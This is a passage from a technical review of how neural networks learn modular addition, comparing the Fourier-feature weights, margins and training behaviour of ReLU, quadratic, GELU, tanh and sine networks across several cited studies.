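| Cosine | Best | 0.196 | 0.707 |
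| Square wave | Cosine | 0.203 | 0.573 |
| Square wave | Best | 0.204 | 0.577 |
| Flat with sloping sides | Best | 0.212 | 0.655 |

Only values in the same column are comparable. With the square activation, cosines have clearly the highest value, as the theorem by Morwani and colleagues requires. With ReLU they have the lowest, and the value for the flat wave with sloping sides is 8% higher than theirs. These differences are small, so a ReLU neuron loses little with cosine weights, but there is no reason for it to settle on them.

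Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, reports nearly square input waves in trained ReLU networks. The paper also compares square waves with cosines in untrained networks with weights set by formula, using p = 97 and random phases. With 64 neurons and ReLU, networks with square-wave inputs and cosine outputs get 44.5% of the pairs right, while those with cosines in both layers get 36.5%. With the square activation, square-wave inputs get 80.2% and cosines get 95.6%. Square waves keep their advantage under ReLU at larger widths, but it becomes tiny (98.5% against 97.9% with 256 neurons).

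Swaroop explains the result by dividing a neuron's mean contribution to the right answer by its standard deviation. Under ReLU this ratio is 0.299 for square-wave inputs with cosine outputs, 0.281 for cosines in both layers, and 0.258 for square waves in both layers, so the flattening helps in the input layer and hurts in the output layer. Square waves in both layers would also have the lowest average margin in the table, at 0.177.

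Swaroop suggests that training may favour square waves because they give higher accuracy. The gradient gives a more direct explanation, since it starts to flatten the input wave while the weights are still small. This explanation also predicts that the output weights stay much closer to a cosine.

### From one neuron to a network

The table gives average margins of a single neuron, not maximum margins of a network, and a network built from the neurons with the best average margin might not reach that maximum. Morwani and colleagues rule this out for the quadratic activation by constructing an explicit network.

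For very wide untied networks, a symmetry argument rules it out for ReLU as well. From any neuron, we can make copies by shifting the weights for the first number by any amount, those for the second number by any amount, and the output weights by the sum of the two. We then multiply all the indices in these copies by each number from 1 to p − 1, modulo p, and build a network from all the results. Each copy has the same weight size and average margin as the original neuron. Some combination of shifts and multiplication turns any wrong answer for any pair into any other, so the network gives all right answers the same output and all wrong answers the same output, which makes every margin equal.

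The network needs p²(p − 1) neurons, or 11,638 for p = 23, but its smallest margin is as large as the neuron's average margin allows. No network with the same L2 norm, the norm that matches ReLU's degree, has a larger margin than one made from the best single neurons. The argument that Morwani and colleagues use for the square activation also shows that a network with the largest margin can contain only these best neurons, none of which is a pure cosine when p is large.

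This argument reduces the missing description of the best ReLU network to finding the single-neuron shape with the largest average margin. It fails for tied networks because the two numbers share weights, which can't be shifted separately for each number. It also doesn't cover networks too narrow to hold all the copies, or establish whether training reaches the maximum.

### A neuron that switches off

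A cosine neuron is active on about half of all pairs. A ReLU neuron active on very few pairs can behave quite differently, and Memana uses this to show that training need not lead a single neuron to a single frequency.

The setting is one untied ReLU neuron trained by gradient flow without weight decay, using cross-entropy on the full table of pairs modulo a prime p of at least 5. One neuron can't solve the task, so the question is only which direction its weights settle in. The language model Claude Fable 5, under the direction of Lionel Levine, posed the open problem of whether a neuron that starts active on at least one pair must almost surely end up with all its non-constant Fourier energy at one frequency.

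Memana starts the neuron so that it is active only on the pair (0, 0), with a small positive input s. The output weight for the right answer, 0, is lower than all the others by g. The neuron therefore lowers the score of the right answer relative to the wrong ones, so the gradient reduces s. It also reduces g, but g² − ps²/(2(p − 1)) stays constant. If g starts large enough, s therefore reaches zero before g does, in finite time. The neuron is then inactive on every pair, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change again.

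In the frozen neuron, each weight vector has one value at 0 and another everywhere else. Apart from a constant, such a vector is a single spike, which has the same energy at every frequency. Each frequency's share is therefore 2/(p − 1), or 1/11 for p = 23. Slightly different starting weights end up in a similar state, so the failure has positive probability under Gaussian initialization.

That probability can be extremely small. The proof needs a start in which exactly one pair is active, which requires that at most one of the p sums u[a] + v[a] be positive. For p = 23 and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, the probability of meeting that requirement is about 3 in a million. Neurons might also fail to align from other starts, but the theorem doesn't establish how often.

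An appendix, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana reviewed and edited, gives a second counterexample in which the neuron stays active. The output weight for the right answer to (0, 0) starts above the others, and the neuron's activation on that pair grows without limit. On pairs that share a number with it, such as (0, 5), the neuron's input to the ReLU rises to the activation threshold and stays there, because activating on them would raise the score of a wrong answer. The neuron memorizes one pair and gives no information about any other, and its energy again approaches an even spread over the frequencies. For p = 23, its average margin is about 0.013 on the scale of the table above. Gradient flow can therefore end far from the best neuron when ReLU keeps the neuron inactive on the other pairs.

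The appendix also shows that neurons can switch off under full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size, and with smooth activations that are zero for all negative inputs. The proofs don't cover momentum, Adam, small random batches or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is positive everywhere.

The counterexample doesn't conflict with the margin theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which concerns wide networks with a square activation. It also doesn't show that wide ReLU networks fail to learn Fourier features, because an inactive neuron adds nothing to any score and the other neurons can solve the task without it. Weight decay would shrink the inactive neuron's weights towards zero without changing their direction, so the neuron would become negligible without ever aligning.

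## What trained ReLU networks look like

The gradient calculation predicts that a ReLU neuron's phases stay aligned during training but its weights, mainly the input weights, drift away from a pure cosine. Measurements of trained networks support the prediction about phases almost without exception, but they differ on shape. One group finds input weights that follow cosines almost perfectly, while a later paper finds input weights closer to square waves.

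### Near-perfect cosines in a tied network

He and colleagues trained a tied network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs, starting from ordinary random weights. They used AdamW with a constant step size of 10⁻⁴. AdamW is a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient and applies weight decay by shrinking every weight slightly at each step.

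After training, each neuron has one large Fourier component in its input weights and one at the same frequency in its output weights. The paper plots the weights of three neurons alongside the cosines obtained from their Fourier transforms, and the two match almost perfectly in both layers, though this is a comparison by eye on a small sample. A plot of the Fourier components of ten neurons also shows each concentrated on a single frequency.

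The trained ReLU networks also have the other features of the closed-form quadratic solution. The output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ, as a plot of ψ against 2φ shows. The neurons cover all 11 frequencies, with an average of about 47 neurons per frequency. The magnitudes stay close to their mean in both layers, so no neuron dominates.

To check that the phases are evenly spread, He and colleagues averaged the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over the neurons of one frequency. All the averages are close to zero. These four multiples include the largest unwanted waves for both the square and ReLU. The check is weaker at distinguishing evenly spaced phases from random ones, since the averages for 47 random phases would typically be only about 0.1.

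This network therefore comes close to meeting every condition of Proposition 4.2, even though the proposition is about the quadratic activation and the network was trained with ReLU. He et al. report the same patterns for other values of p if the network is wide enough and training goes well.

### Harmonics early in training

In their second ReLU experiment, each neuron starts with a single frequency and small weights. Harmonics then appear in the pattern that the gradient calculation predicts, but after 30,000 steps they are still small compared with the main frequency.

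Oddly, harmonics appear in the single-frequency experiment but hardly at all in the network that started from random weights. The experiment covers only the initial stage of training, so later training may remove them.

A third experiment, in which He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0, suggests how that could happen. By step 2,200 the network had memorized its training pairs, and one frequency had begun to dominate in each neuron, with noise at the others. Test accuracy was already about 70%, but only because the tied weights give (a, b) and (b, a) the same output, and for roughly that share of the test pairs the mirrored pair was in the training set. The network failed on the test pairs whose mirrored pair was also missing from the training set.

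After that, the weights kept growing while the weaker frequencies faded, and test accuracy rose sharply. From about step 10,000, the loss was so small that weight decay dominated and slowly removed the remaining noise, again leaving one clean frequency per neuron.

He and colleagues attribute this pruning to weight decay. But weight decay shrinks all the frequencies in a neuron by the same proportion, so it can only remove those that the loss gradient doesn't keep restoring. Weight decay should therefore remove noise from missing training pairs, which the gradient doesn't restore, but may leave some of the harmonics, because the ReLU gradient keeps reinforcing them.

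### Flatter waves in untied networks

Morwani and colleagues trained an untied ReLU network on addition modulo 71 with an L2 penalty, and measured the share of the Fourier energy in each neuron's input weights that lies at the neuron's strongest frequency. The share is around 0.9 for most neurons, compared with almost exactly 1 in their network with the square activation and the L(2,3) penalty. A share of 0.9 doesn't by itself show whether the remaining energy is noise or part of a regular shape.

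Swaroop looked at the shape of trained networks with p = 97 and 256 ReLU neurons, with untied input weights and small bias terms. The networks trained on 30% of the pairs, using AdamW with a step size of 10⁻³ and a weight decay of 1.0. Training stopped once validation accuracy, measured on the other 70% of pairs, had not improved for 50,000 steps. Over 15 random seeds, the final networks got 99.98% of the validation pairs right.

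Swaroop describes the input weights in these networks as near-binary square waves. Most of the weights lie near one of two levels, one positive and one negative, and intermediate values occur only around where the wave changes sign.

Not every neuron has such a wave. Swaroop identifies those that do by dividing each neuron's largest Fourier magnitude by its mean magnitude over all the non-constant frequencies. Random weights score 2 or 3. The trained neurons fall into two groups, one above 7.5 and one below 5, and in three of the networks an average of 233 out of 256 neurons are in the higher group. The low-scoring neurons have small output weights, and deleting them changes the accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. The bias terms also matter little. The effective bias, which accounts for any vertical offset in the input weights, averages 0.009, compared with a typical wave height of 0.45.

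In every high-scoring neuron, the two input vectors and the output vector have the same dominant frequency. Across these neurons, the output phase matches the sum of the input phases with a circular correlation (a correlation for angles) of 0.9986. This corresponds to a typical misalignment of about 3° if the errors are small and the phases are well spread. The phases therefore align very closely, even though the waves are not cosines.

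The networks in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, also have matching frequencies and aligned phases. But they use GELU, so these results aren't evidence about ReLU.

### How square the waves are

"Square wave" is a strong description, and Swaroop's own statistics suggest a shape between a square wave and a cosine. The statistic the paper calls bimodality is the share of a neuron's input weights that lie within 10% of its upper or lower level. The paper sets these levels from the 90th percentile of the positive weights and the 10th percentile of the negative ones. A perfect square wave would score 1, and a pure cosine about 0.30. The ReLU networks average 0.68. Excluding neurons whose weights have died away, networks trained the same way with a square activation average 0.27, close to the value for a cosine.

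In a square wave, the third harmonic is a third as large as the main frequency and the fifth is a fifth as large. In the widest networks, the average ratios reach 0.22 for the third and 0.07 for the fifth. The other harmonics have ratios of 0.04 to 0.06, so the fifth is only slightly larger than the rest.

Swaroop suggests that the shortfall comes from noise and the intermediate values near sign changes. Sloping sides alone would explain much of it. The flat-topped wave with sloping sides that had the highest average margin in the earlier comparison has a third harmonic of 0.27 and a fifth of 0.10. The trained waves seem to be somewhat rounder or noisier than that one.

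The paper also compares each neuron's weights with an ideal square wave and an ideal cosine, using the mean squared deviation. It takes the square-wave deviation minus the cosine deviation, so a negative difference means that the square wave fits better. The difference is lower for the high-scoring neurons than for the others in all 15 seeds, with p-values below 10⁻⁵. Swaroop concludes that the high-scoring neurons fit a square wave better than a cosine, but that doesn't follow, because the others average 0.033 and the high-scoring neurons could be below that and still be positive, which would mean that the cosine fits better.

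The test is evidence against pure cosines, which would give a value of about 0.038 at the typical wave height. But if we compare only the third and fifth harmonics, and assume their phases match those of a square wave, the average trained wave is somewhat closer to a cosine than to a square wave. Including the smaller harmonics could shift the result in either direction.

Squared and summed, these ratios imply that between 86% and 93% of a neuron's input energy is at its main frequency, depending on what one assumes about the harmonics that the paper doesn't list. For a perfect square wave, the share would be 81%. So the waves that Swaroop calls nearly square may well have about the same shape as the weights that Morwani and colleagues describe as almost confined to one frequency.

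### Putting the cosines back

Because the phases and frequencies of these networks are so regular, one can ask whether the shape of the waves affects the answers. Swaroop tested this by replacing each neuron's weights with waves of height 1 that kept its main frequency and three phases. The new network had no biases and still used ReLU. When the waves in both layers are cosines, its weights match the closed-form quadratic solution, except that the phases come from the trained network.

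| Network | Right answers on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | 99.98% |
| Cosine inputs, cosine outputs | 99.96% |
| Square-wave inputs, cosine outputs | 99.92% |
| Square waves in both layers | 98.40% |

The trained networks compute nearly the same function as the closed-form solution, even though their input weights have a different shape. The accuracy gap between networks with cosine and square-wave input weights is smaller than the variation between seeds, so higher accuracy is unlikely to explain why the waves stay square at the end of training.

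The bottom row suggests that the output weights are not square. Swaroop didn't examine their shape directly, so this is only indirect support for the prediction that they stay closer to a cosine than the input weights do.

Cosine networks of the same width with random phases get 97.9% of the pairs right, making about 50 times as many errors as the network with trained phases. Training must therefore arrange the phases, or the numbers of neurons at each frequency, better than chance would. Yip and colleagues found similar evidence in transformers, whose errors were smaller than random phases would give.

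The cosine network gets 99.97% when each neuron keeps its own amplitudes and biases, almost the same as when they are set to 1 and 0. Differences in magnitude between neurons are evidently unimportant in a fully trained network.

### Which properties appear first

Swaroop repeated the replacement on networks saved when they first reached 99% accuracy on their training pairs. These networks got essentially none of the held-out pairs right. Unlike the tied network that had memorized its training set, they gained nothing from mirrored pairs.

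No neurons had a clear wave at this point, and the average score for concentration on one frequency was 2.57, no better than for random weights. Yet replacing the weights with cosines at each neuron's strongest frequency gave 81% accuracy, and using square waves for the inputs gave 85%. The same replacement on random weights gave about 1% accuracy, no better than guessing, so the replacement itself doesn't supply the solution.

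Only 16% of the neurons had the same dominant frequency in all three weight vectors, but the circular correlation between output phases and summed input phases was already 0.68 over all neurons. The correlation would be lower if only those 16% were aligned. Many neurons seem to align their phases at a frequency before that frequency dominates all their weights. The quadratic theory describes the same order, because alignment needs only modest growth and one frequency takes longer to outgrow the rest.

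The magnitudes become equal later in training. When Swaroop kept the heights and biases of the memorizing networks, accuracy with cosines fell from 81% to 45%. Keeping them at the end of training made almost no difference.

Wrong labels can stop a network from generalizing without destroying its phases. With 30% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones, the final networks got 0.40% of the held-out pairs right, less than guessing would give. Replacing their weights with cosines raised this to 94.3%, and square-wave inputs raised it to 95.8%. Fewer neurons scored highly as the noise increased, but those that did had aligned phases at every noise level Swaroop tried, with a circular correlation of at least 0.996.

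The replacement keeps only one frequency per neuron, so the networks' errors must come mostly from the discarded frequencies. Cosines with the learned amplitudes and biases still reached 93.6% accuracy, so uneven amplitudes are not the main cause of the errors.

### How many frequencies a network uses

The margin theorem for the quadratic activation requires neurons at every frequency. The network with p = 23 easily meets this requirement. For p = 97, Swaroop reports that the dominant frequencies are roughly uniform over the 48 available. With 233 neurons, a purely random allocation would miss at least one frequency in about three networks out of ten, so some of these networks may be missing frequencies. A missing frequency matters less under ReLU than under the quadratic activation, because ReLU neurons at other frequencies also contribute at their harmonics.

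Transformers use far fewer frequencies. The one that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses 5 of the 56 frequencies for p = 113, and the 100 networks that Yip and colleagues selected for p = 59 use an average of 3.6 of 29. The margin theorem doesn't cover these networks, because their neurons receive the numbers through a shared embedding instead of having their own weight for every number. The shared embedding probably pushes neurons toward the same few frequencies, but neither measurement tests this.

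The gradient of an isolated cosine neuron also doesn't predict the extra input wave at twice the main frequency in Yip and colleagues' networks. This wave most likely arises later in training, when the neurons' updates start to depend on their combined error.

### What could explain the different shapes

Even if the two untied networks agree, the tied network with p = 23 still looks different. A cosine fitted to the wave with flat tops and sloping sides would miss the weights by 28% of their typical size. That error would be visible in a plot, so the p = 23 weights, which cosines fit almost perfectly, can't have the same flat-topped shape.

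| Network | p | Input weights | Training | Shape of input weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, main experiment | 23 | Tied | AdamW, all pairs | Almost perfect cosines |
| He and colleagues, held-out pairs | 23 | Tied | AdamW, weight decay 2.0, 75% of pairs | One clean frequency at the end |
| Morwani and colleagues | 71 | Untied | L2 penalty | About 0.9 of the energy at one frequency |
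| Swaroop | 97 | Untied | AdamW, weight decay 1.0, 30% of pairs | Flattened, between a cosine and a square wave |

**Width and modulus** are the only differences in this list that anyone has varied systematically. Swaroop trained networks of 16 to 512 neurons and found square waves in every network with at least 96. The waves become squarer as width increases from 16 neurons to 96, with bimodality rising from 0.48 to about 0.65, and bimodality then stays between 0.65 and 0.70 in wider networks. Greater width therefore doesn't seem to produce cosines, although even 512 neurons give only about 11 per frequency when p = 97, compared with 47 when p = 23.

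Square waves also appear for p = 73, 80, 96, 101, 102 and 149, three of which are not prime. With p = 61, the network failed to reach near-perfect accuracy, which Swaroop attributes to the training set of only about 1,116 pairs. Nobody has checked whether the waves still appear at p = 23 with the rest of the setup unchanged.

The tied network trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0 also ended up with clean single frequencies, so strong weight decay and missing training pairs are not enough together to produce square waves in that setting. This doesn't rule out weight decay as a cause. At each step, AdamW shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the step size. If that experiment used the same step size of 10⁻⁴ as the main one, its weights shrank at a fifth of the rate of Swaroop's.

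The optimizer, AdamW, could also help flatten the waves, but at most it strengthens a tendency that comes from ReLU. Both groups used AdamW, and Swaroop's networks with a square activation have no square waves. AdamW could contribute because it divides each gradient by its recent size, so it moves weights with small gradients nearly as far as weights with large ones. In the extreme case, only the sign of the gradient matters, and the sign of a cosine is a square wave.

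Tying the input weights is the most visible difference between the two sides, but I would not give it much importance without an experiment.

In the limit of large p, a tied and an untied neuron with the same wave shapes have the same average margin, so the first stage of training favors flatter input waves equally in both. Tying matters once the neurons interact, because only tied networks have false peaks at 2a and 2b. The known remedy for those peaks is to add a wave at twice the frequency, which would move the weights further from a pure cosine.

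The length of training may also matter. Swaroop measured the waves only twice, when the networks had memorized their training pairs and when training ended, and the flat shape appeared in between. Measurements throughout training would show whether the waves flatten early, as expected from the gradient, or only after long exposure to weight decay.

Swaroop's experiments test only two of these explanations, width and modulus. They leave weight tying, weight decay, the optimizer and the share of training pairs unchanged. Separating the explanations would take little compute, since all of the paper's training took about 32 hours on a laptop graphics card. A good start would be to train the p = 97 network with tied weights and the p = 23 network with untied ones, and to report the size of the third harmonic in both.

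The table compares trained ReLU networks with the closed-form quadratic solution, one property at a time.

| Property | Does it hold under ReLU? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single frequency | Mostly | One frequency dominates nearly every neuron that matters, but harmonics remain in the untied networks of Morwani and colleagues and Swaroop |
| Phase alignment | Yes | ψ = 2φ in the tied network of He and colleagues; circular correlation of 0.9986 in Swaroop's untied networks |
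| All frequencies used | Yes for p = 23, roughly for p = 97, no in transformers | All 11 for p = 23; roughly uniform over 48 for p = 97; about 4 of 29 in Yip and colleagues' transformers |
| Equal magnitudes | Approximately, by the end of training | Magnitudes close to their mean for p = 23; making them equal costs almost no accuracy for p = 97 |
| Pure cosine shape | Disputed for input weights, little measured for output weights | Almost perfect cosines for p = 23; third harmonic of up to 0.22 in the input weights for p = 97 |

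## Experiments that change the activation

He and colleagues took the trained ReLU network with tied weights, p = 23 and 512 neurons, whose weights closely match the closed-form quadratic solution, and replaced its activation without retraining. The network still computed every pair correctly with x² and with several functions that look unlike ReLU, but it did no better than guessing with x or x³. Replacing the activation shows how the trained weights produce the answer, but it shows much less about which weights an activation leads to. Testing that requires training with the activation.

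### Swapping the activation after training

The last column of the table gives the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest score, as a fraction of the main peak's height. These values are calculated rather than measured, and they assume aligned cosine weights with evenly spread phases and a ≠ b.

| Activation at test time | Loss | Accuracy | Calculated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
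| ReLU (original) | 1.194 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 67% |
| \|x\| | 0.000 | 100% | 67% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% | 50% |
| x⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 33% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% | 20% |
| log(1 + e²ˣ), a softplus | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% | about 50% for small inputs |
| eˣ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | about 50% for small inputs |
| x | 4.246 | 4.1% | no peak |
| x³ | 3.891 | 3.6% | no peak |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 1/23, or 4.3%. Equal probabilities for all 23 answers would give a loss of 3.14. The losses for x and x³ are higher, so these two networks assign somewhat high probabilities to wrong answers.

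The activations split this way because of parity. As in the ReLU calculation, the activation's input is proportional to cos s, and only the cos 2s component of its output remains after averaging over phases. Shifting s by π reverses the sign of an odd activation's output but leaves cos 2s unchanged, so the output has no cos 2s component. Softplus and eˣ also have odd parts, but these mostly cancel, as ReLU's does.

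The even part of the activation has to rise away from zero, as it does in all the activations that passed the test. He and colleagues conclude in their blog post that any activation with a non-zero even component works, which is too broad. Cosine is even, but it falls on either side of zero, so with small weights its cos 2s component is negative and the right answer would get the lowest score.

The higher powers have larger losses partly because they raise the false peaks. With x⁴, the factor that depends on a − b becomes a fourth power of the cosine, and the peaks at 2a and 2b reach two thirds of the main peak's height. With x⁸ they reach four fifths. They stay lower than the peak at the right answer, so accuracy stays at 100% while the loss rises.

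The size of the weights also matters. If all neurons have the same input magnitude and the same output magnitude, and these two numbers are chosen to fit the losses for ReLU and x⁴, the same formulas predict a loss of 0.04 to 0.06 for x⁸, in line with the reported 0.051, and a loss too small to register for x². (The ReLU loss is at the limit of single-precision arithmetic, so the zeros for |x| and x² mean only that those losses are even smaller.) For the softplus and eˣ, the even parts alone would give losses of a few times 10⁻⁵ at most, so most of the reported loss probably comes from odd parts that don't cancel completely.

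The result for x⁸ also implies that the trained network's phases are spread more evenly than random phases would be. He et al. checked that the multiples of the input phase φ average out up to 4φ, but the eighth power produces waves with leftover phases of up to 10φ. By a rough calculation, a network with about 47 random phases per frequency would get several per cent of the pairs wrong with x⁸, but the trained network gets none wrong.

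### What the swap leaves open

He et al. use the swap to motivate their analysis of training with a square activation. This is reasonable for the finished network, because the learned frequencies and phases clearly work with a square, but it doesn't follow that training with a square would produce the same weights.

One reason for doubt is that x⁴ and |x| pass the same test although they would train a neuron differently. If a pure cosine neuron with aligned phases uses x², its output weights receive no gradient at twice its frequency. With x⁴, the gradient there is a quarter as large as the gradient at the main frequency, and with |x| it is a fifth as large and has the opposite sign. All three activations get every pair right with the trained weights, so accuracy after a swap doesn't show which of these gradients shaped the weights.

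The ratio of a tied neuron's input magnitude to its output magnitude can also depend on the activation. When gradient flow starts from small weights, this ratio becomes about √2 with a quadratic activation and about 1 with ReLU. Changing the ratio in every neuron at once only multiplies all the scores by a constant, so the network's answers stay the same.

The two activations also produce slightly different weights from the same kind of initialization. When He and colleagues initialized each neuron with a single frequency and trained with a quadratic activation and plain stochastic gradient descent, the other frequencies stayed at zero. Under ReLU, small harmonics appeared.

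The swap also doesn't show that the ReLU weights maximize the margin of a quadratic network. Any network that gets every pair right can reach a low loss if its weights are large enough. Testing for a maximum would require dividing the margin by the appropriate power of the weight norm, and He and colleagues don't report this normalized margin. Their network couldn't reach the maximum in the theorem by Morwani and colleagues anyway, because that maximum requires equal margins on all pairs, and the false peaks of a tied network make the margins unequal.

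The reverse swap, from a square to ReLU, would be a harder test. A square never produces the φ and 3φ waves, so training with one doesn't favor weights that make them cancel. The 33-neuron network with three phases per frequency is exact under a square but fails under ReLU because these waves don't cancel. A quadratic network with many well-spread phases should still work after the swap, but one that relies on a few large neurons might not.

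### Why training with a square is unstable

He et al. report that training with quadratic activations is often unstable and leaves the neurons very unequal, because a few neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned grow faster and dominate the output.

The cause is the homogeneity degree. With degree 3, a neuron that is twice as large grows four times as fast, which is twice the relative rate. Aligned ReLU neurons have degree 2, so they all grow at the same relative rate.

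In the small-weight equations, a neuron's initial phase alignment matters much more with a square activation than with ReLU. Suppose two tied neurons start with the same magnitude in both layers, one with its phases aligned and the other 90° out of alignment. With a square, by the time the aligned neuron's output weights have grown a hundredfold, the misaligned neuron's have grown less than fourfold, and the aligned neuron contributes nearly 20,000 times as much to the scores. With ReLU, the misaligned neuron's output weights have grown 87-fold by the same point, and the aligned neuron contributes only about 1.3 times as much.

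This matters for modular addition because phase averaging needs many neurons of similar strength at each frequency. If a few neurons dominate, their unwanted waves remain. The dominant neurons can also lower the loss enough to weaken the gradient for the slower neurons before they have grown, which fits the insufficient growth that He and colleagues describe.

As a remedy, they suggest either normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that the steps don't explode as the weights grow, or spherical gradient descent, which keeps the weights at a fixed overall size. They don't specify what gets normalized, which matters because dividing the whole network's gradient by one number slows all the neurons down equally and leaves their relative growth unchanged. Reducing the inequality would require normalizing each neuron separately. They report no experiments with normalized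 or spherical gradient descent.

Quadratic networks can reach good solutions despite the instability. Morwani and colleagues trained one with gradient descent and an L(2,3) penalty, and its neurons spread almost evenly over the frequencies. However, the closed-form quadratic solution requires neurons of equal strength, and in the experiments by He and colleagues, ReLU training rather than quadratic training reliably produced them.

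### GELU, ReLU and tanh in deeper networks

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks with three activations: ReLU, the smooth GELU, and tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. They used p = 97 and trained on 1,882 pairs, a fifth of the total. Each network adds learned encodings of the two numbers and passes the result through four hidden layers.

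The table shows how many of the five seeds reached 99% accuracy on unseen pairs within 400,000 steps. It also shows the mean delay, the number of steps between reaching 99% accuracy on the training pairs and reaching it on the unseen ones.

| Task and settings | GELU | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, width 256, weight decay 0.002 | 0 | 2; 266,000 steps | 3; 242,667 steps |
| Addition, width 512, weight decay 0.0005 | 5; 45,600 steps | 5; 196,800 steps | 2; 188,000 steps |
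| Multiplication, width 512, weight decay 0.001 | 5; 24,400 steps | 5; 93,200 steps | 3; 102,667 steps |

The means leave out seeds that never generalized. Tanh therefore looks slightly faster than ReLU in the second row, although three of the five tanh runs failed and none of the ReLU runs did.

GELU is about four times as fast as ReLU in the wider networks but fails completely in the narrower ones. Manir and Rupa attribute the failure to weight decay strong enough to stop GELU networks from memorizing the training pairs. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the two addition settings also differ in width and learning rate. But a separate test supports their explanation. At width 512 and the higher learning rate, GELU networks with a weight decay of 0.002 failed to memorize in all three seeds.

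Multiplication is presented as a qualitatively different task, but the experiments leave out zero, and without it the task is equivalent to addition modulo 96. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 96. This relabelling should not affect a network that learns its own encoding of the numbers. The multiplication results are best read as a repeat of the addition experiment with a different weight decay.

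The activation seems to affect the speed of learning more than the kind of solution. In a GELU network and a ReLU network trained on addition, the five strongest frequencies held 74.7% and 75.6% of the energy in the number encodings, compared with about 10% if the energy were spread evenly. The ReLU network took three times as long to reach that level. The comparison uses one seed per activation and doesn't measure phases or harmonics.

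Manir and Rupa also suggest that GELU is faster because it lets the weights shrink sooner to the size at which networks generalize. In their comparison, the typical weight size at generalization was nearly the same for both activations, but ReLU took 6.9 times as long to reach it. However, the GELU network had twice the weight decay. With equal weight decay, the delays in their single runs were 54,000 steps for GELU and 180,000 for ReLU, a ratio of 3.3.

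### Does tanh contradict the even-part account?

Tanh is an odd function, like x and x³, but 8 of the 15 runs that used it generalized. If a network could add only with the even part of its activation, none of these runs should have generalized.

The hidden layers in these networks have biases, however, and a bias gives tanh an even part. For small x,

tanh(x − 0.66) ≈ −0.58 + 0.67x + 0.38x²

The x² term can play the same role as in a quadratic network, and pairing neurons whose phases are half a turn apart cancels the x term as usual. A constant added to a neuron's input weights would have the same effect.

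Depth alone doesn't change the parity, because an odd function of an odd function is still odd. But the parity argument assumes that single-frequency neurons feed the output directly with twice their input phase, and a deeper network doesn't have to be arranged that way.

Kam and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer and a cubic activation can add if one number enters at twice the frequency of the other. A tied neuron can do this if its input weights contain both frequencies. So x³ fails when swapped in for ReLU because the trained weights suit a different activation, not because cubic networks cannot add.

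The tanh results therefore don't contradict the even-part account of the trained ReLU network, but they are evidence against extending it to every network that learns modular addition. They also don't confirm the account, because Manir and Rupa did not examine the frequencies in their tanh networks. A proper test would be to train a tanh network with one hidden layer and no biases, keeping the mean of each neuron's input weights at zero. If the parity argument is right, such a network cannot succeed with aligned single-frequency neurons, though it might learn neurons with two frequencies.

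### Training with a sine

The sine is also odd, and it solves the task with input weights that rise in a straight line instead of forming waves. In Huang and Li's two-neuron network for adding two numbers, one neuron can have an input weight of 2πj/p for each number j, so that it outputs sin(2π(a + b)/p). The other has the same weights plus π/4, which adds π/2 over the two numbers and turns the sine into a cosine. Output weights of sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p) then give c a score of cos(2π(a + b − c)/p), which is highest at the right answer.

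Without that offset, a sine network can fail when the right answer is 0, because the sine is odd. Huang and Li also describe a sine network with (p − 1)/2 neurons and no biases that works for any number of inputs, but for odd p they guarantee an accuracy of only 1 − 1/p. One can build it from neurons that output sin(2πk(a + b)/p), with output weights sin(2πkc/p). The scores then have a peak at the right answer and an equally deep trough at its negative. When the right answer is 0, the peak and trough fall in the same place and cancel, so every score is zero.

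Sine networks also did better than ReLU networks when trained. Huang and Li trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo 307, using AdamW without weight decay and the same widths, data and training budgets for both activations. The sine networks were more accurate on both training and test data, and their advantage grew as the width fell, until the networks became too narrow to train well. A small transformer that added three numbers modulo 97 also needed substantially fewer examples with a sine in its feed-forward layer than with ReLU or GELU.

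The gap between the sine and ReLU networks was widest when they were trained on sums of 2 to 19 numbers and tested on much longer ones. With enough data, the sine networks stayed almost perfect on sums of up to 811 numbers, while the ReLU networks did poorly even on the lengths they had trained on and soon fell to chance on longer ones. This agrees with the theorem that a ReLU network without biases can't be right for two lengths that differ modulo p.

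On sums of three numbers modulo 97, sine networks beat ReLU networks by less when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent than with AdamW. ReLU networks reached about the same test accuracy with both optimizers. With stochastic gradient descent, sine networks learned much more slowly after fitting the training data and never matched their AdamW results.
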